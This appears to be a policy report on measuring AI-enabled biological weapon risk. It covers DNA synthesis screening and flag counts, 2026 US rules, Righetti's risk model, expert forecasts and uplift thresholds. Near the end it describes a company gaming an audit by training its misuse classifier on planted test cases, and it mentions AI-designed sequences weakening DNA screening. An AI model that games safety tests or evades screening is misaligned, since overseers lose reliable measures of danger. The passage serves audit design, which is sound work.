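Evidence on false alarms is mostly about their cost. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that participants at an industry workshop in 2008 were already complaining about how common false alarms were. The following year, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected and continually updated list, which would have been faster and cheaper than having experts review matches. Critics objected that it would be less thorough, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months.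 *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) reports that many people who commented on US government guidance still named manually reviewing false alarms as the greatest cost of screening.

Screening tools also differ in which sequences they flag. EBRC describes a project in which four developers ran the same sequences through their software. The organisers had to create one category for sequences that the tools neither flagged nor cleared, and another for sequences on which the tools gave conflicting results. One company could therefore flag an order that another would not.

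No provider, industry body or government agency appears to publish totals for flagged, refused or referred orders, or to have publicly confirmed that a customer ordered DNA to cause harm. IFP states that there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but that would still be true if a provider had refused a malicious order and the FBI had quietly dealt with the customer. The best-known suspicious orders came from people testing the system, including a Guardian reporter who obtained a small fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006.

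In 2006 seven DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium and worked out a protocol with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Twenty years later, there are still no public totals showing how often anyone has used that protocol or its successors.

Providers have commercial reasons to say little about flagged orders. EBRC notes that even legitimate customers might avoid a company known for reporting people to the FBI. An order can also reveal a drug company's unpublished research, so providers are reluctant to share details with anyone, especially competitors.

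The law has given DNA providers few reasons to disclose more about flagged orders. American guidance encouraged them to report suspicious orders but set no clear threshold, and EBRC heard that companies relied on intuition and behaved very differently. Workshop participants could not agree, for example, on what to do when a customer stops answering questions. Some thought this was a warning sign, because the customer might be looking for a less careful supplier, while others thought the customer had probably missed an email or lost interest. Baum and colleagues add that companies may be liable because they can't prove that they screened to the best available standard. Such a company might also worry that published figures would be used in a lawsuit.

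Security is the best argument for withholding some of the data. IFP argues that would-be attackers should not be able to tell which companies screen, so it opposes publishing lists of those that do. Its authors took part in one unpublished test of the industry and have reviewed two others, all kept private partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. These concerns support hiding company names and technical details, but a national total published a year late would reveal neither and would let outsiders compare one year with the next.

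### What a count of flags would measure

Published totals would still need careful interpretation. Among the five tests for a partial signal, flagged orders do well on position in the chain. A refused order shows that someone tried to obtain a material, but that this attempt failed. A filled order moves the customer further along the chain but still leaves the laboratory work, where most novices in the Active Site trial failed.

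Most flags come from legitimate research, so a flag is weak evidence of harmful intent. Scientists need pathogen DNA to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. EBRC points out that many sequences unique to regulated organisms are harmless, while some hazardous sequences come from unregulated organisms. A flag is therefore a more reliable sign that a sequence resembles one on a list than that it is dangerous. Human follow-up reduces false alarms, but a refused customer may just be a student who did not realise what the order contained.

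Each provider knows how many orders it received, but outsiders cannot see these totals. Estimates of how much of the industry screens orders also measure different things. Baum and colleagues estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body founded in 2009, screen about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA and says that too few screen. Both can be right if the largest companies make most of the DNA. The 80% figure would overstate the share of malicious orders that are screened, because a malicious customer would not choose a supplier at random.

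Even complete screening would not capture every attempt. The best-known biological attacks since 1980, by the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, all used bacteria that already existed, so a perfect record of DNA orders would have missed them. It would also have missed the alleged ricin plot in India, since ricin comes from a plant. Such a record would be most useful for detecting attacks that rely on synthetic DNA, which have not yet happened. IFP names live pathogens as a comparably important point of control.

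Detection effort has varied a lot. According to Rutgers University's summary, the 2024 American rules required providers to check sequences of 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA) or longer, and the minimum was to drop to 50 in October 2026. Tools that look for approximate matches raise more false alarms when they compare shorter stretches, according to Baum and colleagues. The lower minimum could therefore have increased the number of flags even if people ordered the same things.

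The definition of a dangerous sequence was due to change on the same day. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that the new standard would judge a sequence by what it does instead of what it resembles, and that the promised guidance was still missing less than two weeks before the change. IFP also reports that AI-designed sequences have been able to weaken screening. Developers updated their tools in response, and each update can also change the number of flagged orders.

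The count of flagged orders has low resistance to adaptation, which is partly a sign that screening works. IFP expects screening to work as much by deterring people as by blocking them, and compares it to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. If DNA screening deters people in the same way, the most cautious plotters will never place an order and so will never appear in the count. The IFP piece was written by employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds screening tools, so they have an interest in the policy succeeding, but their point about deterrence is still plausible.

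### Pooling orders without revealing them

Providers can't see one another's orders, so nobody can tell whether five refusals at five companies involved one persistent customer or five unrelated ones. A company also can't see when an order that looks harmless by itself belongs to a larger pattern. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a central clearinghouse that would have investigated matches, looked for related orders at other companies, and contacted the provider and the police about suspicious ones. The IGSC has a way for its members to share information, but EBRC reports that they very rarely use it.

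Participants in EBRC's workshops discussed a similar repository for worrying orders, run by a third party. They suggested MITRE (a nonprofit that already handles sensitive safety reports for airlines), a national laboratory or an independent biosecurity organisation. Companies might trust such a body more than a competitor or the FBI, but participants doubted that providers would hand over information that could expose their customers' secrets. IFP says early work on a clearinghouse has begun.

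SecureDNA tries to avoid the problem with cryptography. The provider's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and, with the help of several outside servers, scrambles them using a secret key. No single server holds the whole key. In the paper's example, scrambling requires at least three of five servers. A central database contains dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way, so it can report any matches to the provider without reading the rest of the order.

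The database can also keep a log of matches from every provider that uses the system. Baum and colleagues designed the log to spot related orders at different companies, but it could also be used for statistics. Because the total length of DNA that providers submit is visible to the database, an analyst could calculate matches per million nucleotides by a single definition, which no published count of flags allows. The log would not show why a customer wanted the DNA or what happened after the match, so it would help far more with calculating match rates than with distinguishing dangerous orders from legitimate ones. It would reveal patterns across the industry only if most providers joined.

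Shared credentials could supply some of the missing information about customers. IFP describes a system in which a scientist would prove a legitimate need once and then use the same credential with every DNA provider and AI company. This would save money and could reveal suspicious behaviour that no single company would notice. It would also create a list of people with access to dangerous material, and some of EBRC's participants warned that criminals would try to steal those people's passwords.

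### The rules in November 2026

American guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010 until April 2024, when the White House issued a framework that required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they screened orders. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

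*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a policy that requires federally funded scientists to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers' identities, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years, up from three under the old framework. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists or institutions that violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

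The reporting rule could matter most for measurement. Under the old framework, suppliers used their own judgment in reporting suspicious orders. Under the new one, verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve, and NIST will standardise the procedure. The government could then have two national data series, one of flagged orders and one of unresolved concerns, for the part of the market the policy covers. It is unclear whether anyone will publish them.

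The policy covers only part of the market, because it does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money or companies that serve only such customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes several specialists who welcomed the policy but saw gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

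Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the private market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover every provider selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests. The main provisions listed in National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) include screening rules from the Department of Commerce and a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, but no duty to report flagged orders or pool data. The House bill, H.R. 10197, has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early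 in its next term.

Support for a legal screening requirement is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to mandate screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. DNA companies want a requirement too. Jason Gammack, who runs one, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that careful providers sometimes turn away business that less careful ones can take. He also mentions a California bill, AB 1864, with similar requirements, but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid. Record-keeping would help investigators after an event, but it would produce statistics only if someone also had the power to collect and compare the records.

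Britain has government guidance on screening and, according to IFP, made mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 Biological Security Strategy. A study that IFP cites estimates that every £1 spent on it would save British society £3.50 in pandemic losses. The EU's Biotech Act includes screening as a security provision, and New Zealand has also introduced legislation. IFP wrote in June 2026 that governments had yet to put mandates into practice. IFP's brief descriptions of the British and EU measures don't mention compulsory reports of flagged orders or a shared database.

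The definitions are at least becoming more alike. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares an international standard, the British guidance, the IGSC's protocol and the 2024 American framework. All four call for checking every customer's identity and looking more closely at anyone who orders a sequence of concern. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) adds that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want American customers. IFP knows of a German provider that adopted a better screening tool for that reason. If governments decided to collect national figures, common checks would make them easier to compare.

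### A rise in flags after a model release

Suppose the American system works as planned, and flags rise in the months after a company releases a much more capable AI model. An example shows how little anyone could learn from that rise alone. Its numbers are invented, except for the 0.85% flag rate, which comes from the SecureDNA study. Providers receive a million orders a year and flag 8,500 of them. Ten of the flagged orders are malicious, and the new model doubles that to 20. After follow-up, providers refuse 1% of innocent flagged customers and 80% of malicious ones. Investigators then confirm half of the malicious orders that providers refused.

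| What the analyst counts | Before the model, per year | After the model, per year | Time needed to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged orders | 8,500 | 8,510 | About 530 years |
| Refused orders | 93 | 101 | About 9 years |
| Orders that investigators confirm as malicious | 4 | 8 | A little over 2 years |

The times use the same standard of proof as the earlier examples. The count of all flags varies by chance by about 92 a year, so ten extra orders would go unnoticed in it.

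A rise large enough to notice would therefore probably have an innocent cause. If flags rose by 10%, or 850 a year, malicious orders could explain the increase only by growing from 10 to 860. Growth in legitimate research, more active testers or a change in the rules would be much more likely explanations. The model might also cause a rise without any increase in danger, because a tool that helps people do biology will lead some of them to order more DNA for good reasons. Such a rise would be modest evidence that the model makes people better at biology, but not that more people were trying to build weapons.

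A steady count of flagged orders would not rule out misuse of the model either. Ten additional malicious orders would hardly change the total, and some plotters would use suppliers that don't screen or methods that need no synthetic DNA. An unknown amount of time would also pass between asking the model for a plan and placing an order.

As suppliers join the new reporting system over the coming year, reports to the authorities should increase even if customers' orders don't change. AI companies will release new models during the same months, so anyone who compares 2026 with 2028 could easily attribute to the models an increase that came from the policy. A useful baseline can therefore begin only once the policy is fully in force.

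The counts would be much more informative with additional data, especially the result of each follow-up, reported in a few standard categories, and the total number of orders. In the example, counting confirmed cases instead of flags reduces the wait from five centuries to about two years. The FBI would have to tell whoever compiles the statistics how its investigations ended, at least as yearly totals.

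The longer record-keeping period could solve much of the problem with changing software. If suppliers keep the actual sequences, a trusted body could take a random sample of orders from each year and run the samples through one fixed version of a screening tool. Any remaining trend would reflect changes in what customers ordered rather than changes in the tools. The sample would have to be large and trade secrets would need strong protection, but suppliers would not have to do anything new when an order is placed.

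Separating customers by type would help isolate the effect of AI. If a model mainly helps novices, suspicious orders should increase first among new customers with no link to a laboratory. Established institutions would provide a comparison group, since a software change or a new research trend would affect their orders too. The comparison would be imperfect because new biotechnology companies also lack a track record, and because a plotter inside a university would be counted among the established institutions.

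Even a clear rise in flagged orders from novices would not show that AI caused it unless someone knew which of them had used an AI model, and for what. Investigators could record this when they search a suspect's devices. Matching the customer lists of DNA and AI companies would cover more people, but it would expose thousands of innocent scientists to scrutiny to find a handful of cases. To estimate how many malicious orders customers place, an analyst must also know what share of them the checks catch. That share can't be calculated from the flags alone, but planted test orders might provide an estimate.

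## Estimating and checking risk without observed attacks

AI companies can't wait for years of clean figures on DNA orders before deciding whether to release a model. Someone has to estimate the chance of an attack from the test results they have now. Righetti proposed a way to do this in his 2025 report for GovAI. He considers a single scenario, in which up to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

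### From a test result to expected deaths

Righetti multiplies six inputs to get an expected number of deaths a year:

people × laboratory success × operational success × motive × spread × deaths

Operational success means overcoming the obstacles outside the laboratory work, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. (Some of his tables label this row as the share of people who would be caught, but his arithmetic treats the figures as success rates.) These are his central estimates for people without AI help.

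| Input | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
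| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Multiplying the first five rows for each group and adding the results gives a 0.16% chance of such an epidemic each year. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, give 0.15%. The biologists make up less than one in a thousand of the people in the table but account for about three quarters of the risk.

The inputs vary widely in quality. Righetti took the number of people from American education and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world, and the number of deaths from records of natural pandemics. For laboratory success he relied mainly on expert estimates, which differed by several powers of ten. He also had to guess how long plotters would persist, and compared past terrorist plots with things like diets and gym memberships. He assumed that only 8% of those who spent a month on a plot would continue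 for a year. The experts he surveyed expected most successful novices to come from this group, so an AI model would have to speed novices up greatly to change the overall success rate.

Motive was even harder to estimate. Past plots suggested a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates a year, based on roughly two people in 30 years who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could. Plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. Some survey answers were as high as 100, which Righetti thought unreasonable. He settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

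He then supposed that a future AI model had passed two thresholds. In a three-month trial, the share of graduates who could make a virus would be ten percentage points higher with the model's help. The model would also help people write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scored 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, plans by teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards.

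Most of this sevenfold increase comes from assumptions that neither test would have checked. Changing his central values one step at a time shows how much each change adds.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| Biologists' success also doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% | 4.2 |
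| Graduates and other people also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% | 7.0 |

Only the first change follows directly from the laboratory trial. The planning test doesn't affect the calculation, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with operations would roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who reached that stage. His assumption that more people would try is plausible, since an easier project attracts more people, but no trial can measure the increase.

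The estimate depends especially on the share of biologists with a motive to attack, and there are no events to check that share against. Righetti puts it between 0.03 and 3 per million. At the low end, the same AI model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.05% to 0.9%, a factor of 17. At the high end, it would raise the chance from 1.2% to 3.3%, a factor of 2.6. Two people could therefore accept the same trial result and every other number in the table, yet disagree about whether AI or existing expertise was the main danger. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information might be able to narrow the range.

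Six specialists and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the yearly chance were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read a draft containing his numbers, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. For several inputs, two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The model is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving those disagreements.

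### What experts expected of AI

A larger survey did not show people the answer first. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities.

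| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of non-experts to make a virus would vastly expand what people can do, yet the experts associated it with no more risk than a high score on a written test. They may have taken the score as a sign that much greater practical ability would follow.

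The experts also expected AI to reach this score much later than it did. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025.

By the experts' own reasoning, the risk estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed another panel later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though it covered a slightly broader class of outbreaks that included very costly ones with fewer deaths. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that this panel had 77 members. The two panels may have differed in outlook, or the second may have counted on safeguards. The test score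 may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model had achieved it.

This second panel's predictions for the Active Site laboratory trial were also too high, and its virologists did worst. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to finish and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but 5% did. On two questions that could be checked, experts therefore underestimated how quickly models would pass the written test and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

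After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to one trial, but nobody can tell whether 0.2% is closer to the true risk than 0.3%.

### Why skill at forecasting may not carry over

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Showing that she is well calibrated takes many questions with known answers, which tournaments supply by asking about elections, prices and wars. Most of those events are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, so an estimate that is half a percentage point too high hardly matters. But if the true chance is 0.1%, the same error makes her estimate 0.6%, six times the true chance.

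Forecasters cannot correct that error from experience within a lifetime. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, a year without one is only 1.012 times as likely as it would be if the chance were 1.5%. It would take about 247 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Until then, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of five will score almost exactly as well as one who is right.

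Someone predicting a human-caused epidemic has to combine guesses about motive, skill and spread, as Righetti did, because they lack the hundreds of past cases that an election forecaster can start from. If each of three inputs is double its true value, multiplying them gives an estimate eight times too high.

A good record is still some reason to trust a forecaster on rare events, because careful people are likely to be careful about those too. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, somewhat below the full panel's 0.3%. But the middle half of this group's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference. The whole panel's answers moved closer together in the second survey, but by then its members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of that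 agreement may be imitation.

### A stricter definition of uplift

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues tried to make the evaluations more consistent. Their threshold exceedance framework requires evaluators to decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plans must cover and how much improvement counts as "material". They applied it in the large Amazon planning trial described earlier.

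An improvement is material if it passes a statistical test and is at least 10% of the grading scale. It must appear both when people plan with the model from the start and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Under the framework, evaluators declare uplift only if the model also meets all the supporting criteria. One criterion is that graders rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's. Graders gave 19% of its biology instruction that rating, although the trial found no material uplift in biology.

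One criterion uses the record of past plots. Graders estimate how likely each AI-assisted plan is to succeed, and evaluators compare the average with that record. In one database, Gupta and colleagues found 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. They set the threshold for releasing a weapon at 26% because someone released an agent in 23 of those plots. The graders gave the biological plans an average 7% chance of reaching release. For mass casualties, the threshold was 4% and the average estimate was 2.6%.

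But a test based on past plots is affected by gaps in the record. If two other plots failed unnoticed for every recorded one, the 23 releases would come from 267 plots, and the first bar would fall from 26% to about 9%. The bar for mass casualties would fall to 1.5%, and the plans would exceed it. The trial would lose one of its reassuring results, but its overall verdict would stay the same because it found no material uplift in biology.

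The number of mass-casualty attacks also depends on what the database counts. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know how often attacks caused at least 100 casualties, but they found none that did, so they used the four that caused at least ten. Their count must either leave out the Oregon outbreak, in which hundreds fell ill, or exclude milder illness.

The graders also disagreed. Technical specialists gave the biological plans a 7% chance of releasing a weapon, while specialists in terrorist operations gave them 25%. The framework uses the lower figure, which makes sense if a plan can fail for either technical or operational reasons, but the result then depends on whichever panel rates the attacker's chances lower. The paper describes such ratings as "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", so the trial can't show which panel was right.

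The framework therefore lets companies that use it compare their results, and it prevents them from moving the threshold after seeing those results. This consistency is useful because organisations define uplift so differently. But the scores still need to be validated, because the framework doesn't show that a plan with a higher score is more likely to lead to a real attack.

### How companies decide in the meantime

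Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because their models might be dangerous, without first establishing that they were. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

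The thresholds leave much to judgment. Gupta and colleagues compared the companies' wording and found that OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, Anthropic's to people with an undergraduate-level background, and Google DeepMind's to actors with limited resources. Amazon's threshold is whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and it is the only one of the four with an explicit standard of reliability. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if everyone agreed on what it could do.

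The case for precaution depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards than to put unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Righetti values the extra deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being that dangerous and that safeguards would prevent half of the added harm. Their expected benefit is then $5 billion a year, or $500 million if Righetti's estimate is ten times too high. The harm from an epidemic is also irreversible, while a company can loosen safeguards later if they prove unnecessary.

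Critics can fairly object that all these numbers are guesses. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that concern about biology needs both a sound account of how a particular model would raise the risk and a robust way to test that account, and they found that existing studies were still at an early stage. Safeguards can also make a model refuse a vaccine researcher's question, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Righetti himself says the risk calls for targeted measures and should compete for attention with natural pandemics and other threats to health.

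A more serious objection is that "we cannot rule it out" may always be true. No test can prove that a model is harmless, so a company that waits for proof will either keep its safeguards forever or drop them for commercial reasons. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating within months. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging that decision.

The precautions taken in 2025 were reasonable because the potential harm was large and the measures were limited and reversible. But a company that acts before it has conclusive evidence should say what evidence would lead it to tighten or relax its safeguards.

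### Predictions to write down in advance

Evaluators could do this by stating what they expect to see if a model gives large uplift and what they expect if it gives little. For laboratory trials, a convenient definition of large uplift comes from Parry and colleagues, who asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The other predictions below follow from each signal's weaknesses.

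| Signal | If uplift is large | If uplift is little | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials | About 25% of novices with AI finish, and 5% without | Similar shares of both groups finish | The tasks suit AI unusually well |
| Chatbot flags | More untrained users return with questions about later steps | Most untrained users stop after general questions | A new classifier or more users |
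| Screening flags | Refused orders rise mainly among new customers with no laboratory | Refusals change equally among new and established customers | New rules or new suppliers |
| Police cases | Some untrained suspects got past a step only after AI advice | Suspects used AI mainly for routes, targets or general facts | Police search more devices |

Each prediction also needs a date and a number. In a trial with 77 people in the AI group, as in Active Site's, the chance that at least 12 of them finish is about 98% if 25% of novices can finish with AI, and well below 1% if only 6% can. A trial of that size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, but it could distinguish a fivefold increase from no increase quite well. Evaluators could therefore announce before the trial that 12 or more successes would count as evidence of large uplift.

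The company should also state in advance what it would do with each result. Twelve successes might lead it to restrict the model to vetted users, while several trials with few successes might justify relaxing some filters. Even a clear laboratory result would measure only part of the risk. Parry's panel said a fivefold uplift in such a trial would raise their estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to only 0.7%, because they expected other obstacles to remain.

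### Signals that rise together

If chatbot flags, refused DNA orders and police reports all rise in the same year, they may not be three independent pieces of evidence, and multiplying their likelihood ratios could overstate the risk. Press coverage of AI and biological weapons could raise all three by prompting curious users to ask questions, testers to place orders and worried neighbours to call the police.

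An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Each year has a 30% chance of a major news scare, whether or not AI gives large uplift. In a scare year, each signal has a 90% chance of rising. In a quiet year, each has a 40% chance of rising if uplift is large and 10% if uplift is small.

Taken alone, one signal has a 55% chance of rising if uplift is large (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) and a 34% chance if uplift is small (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Its likelihood ratio is 1.62. Multiplying three such ratios gives 4.2, which would raise someone's confidence in large uplift from 50% to 81%.

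The correct calculation considers the three signals together:

P(all three rise | large uplift) = 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.4³ = 0.264

P(all three rise | little uplift) = 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.219

The ratio is only 1.2, so confidence should rise to 55%. Three rising signals are weaker evidence here than one, because a rise in all three mostly indicates a scare.

If the analyst knows that there was no scare, the ratio becomes 4³, or 64, and her confidence rises to 98%. If she knows that there was one, she learns nothing from the signals. Carefully recording publicity, rule changes and new classifiers may therefore be more useful than adding a fourth signal. Even the ratio of 64 is probably too high, because the signals share other causes, such as general growth in biological research.

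Laboratory trials are valuable in this combination partly because a news scare is unlikely to affect how well novices perform tasks such as keeping cells alive. A trial and a well-documented police case would therefore support each other much more than two sets of flags that are both affected by the same headlines.

### Planted cases and pooled records

Planted test cases would let analysts estimate how many attempts go undetected. An independent team would first agree on legal protection and warn the authorities who might otherwise investigate. It could then send imitations of a plotter's conversations to an AI company, or place test orders with a DNA supplier. The team would record whether the software flagged each case, whether a reviewer recognised the danger and whether anyone referred the case.

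Suppose the system catches 40 of 50 planted cases. The detection probability is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. If the company also found eight real attempts that year, the best estimate of the total number of attempts is 8 / 0.8 = 10. If the system had caught all 50 planted cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

These intervals account only for chance, and the larger uncertainty is whether the planted cases resemble real ones. If real plotters are careful enough that the system catches only 40% of them, eight detections imply 20 attempts. Testers can write cases at several levels of skill and report the results for each level. Planted cases can't test police records, but an auditor could re-examine a sample of closed cases to see how often investigators overlooked a suspect's chatbot history.

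Companies would also need to publish their denominators and the dates of any changes to their classifiers or software, so that outsiders could compare one year with the next.

Pooling records through a trusted body would also make it possible to estimate the total number of plotters, including undetected ones, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose AI companies confirm 20 serious plotters in a year, DNA suppliers confirm 10, and two people appear on both lists. The AI companies have then found two of the suppliers' 10, or 20%. If they also find 20% of all plotters, there are about 20 / 0.2 = 100 in total.

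This estimate is fragile, since it would be 200 with one person on both lists and 67 with three. It would also be too low if careless people tend to appear on both lists while careful ones avoid both, which seems likely. Still, it would give analysts some idea of how many attempts both systems miss, and no company or supplier can calculate it alone. The body would need common definitions, results from the police, and a way to match people without circulating their names.

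### Privacy, secrecy and targets

Pooling could expose innocent people, so the stage at which companies share records matters. In the earlier invented example, a single check of 100 million users would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. A second, independent check would reduce that to about 100. Sharing only cases flagged by both checks would protect almost everyone but miss some plotters. The body could keep the remaining records briefly, allow people to challenge an entry and publish only totals. It may need to delay publishing very small totals, since a report of one case in one country could identify the person.

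Publication could also teach adversaries what companies watch for. A yearly total reveals little about how a system works, but the details of planted test cases show exactly what it misses, so only the testers and the company should have them. Whether to publish the detection probability is harder to decide, because a figure of 80% might deter an attacker while 20% might encourage one. Publishing a broad range, with an auditor's statement that the tests took place, would give up some precision for safety. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting each company's account of itself.

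The hardest problem is that a measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to improve their results on it. Two companies might each face 100 real attempts, of which one detects 80 and the other 20. If regulators treat detected attempts as a sign of danger, the second company looks four times safer because its monitoring is worse. Planted cases correct this at first. The companies would catch about 80% and 20% of them, and by dividing their real detections by those rates, both would estimate about 100 attempts.

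But the second company could train its classifier on the planted cases. If the classifier learned to catch 90% of them while still detecting only 20 real attempts, the company's estimate would fall from 100 to 22, and it would appear to have excellent monitoring and few plotters. Outside testers can guard against this by writing new cases every year and running some of the old ones alongside them. A system that catches nearly all of the old cases but few of the new ones has probably learned to recognize the old cases specifically.
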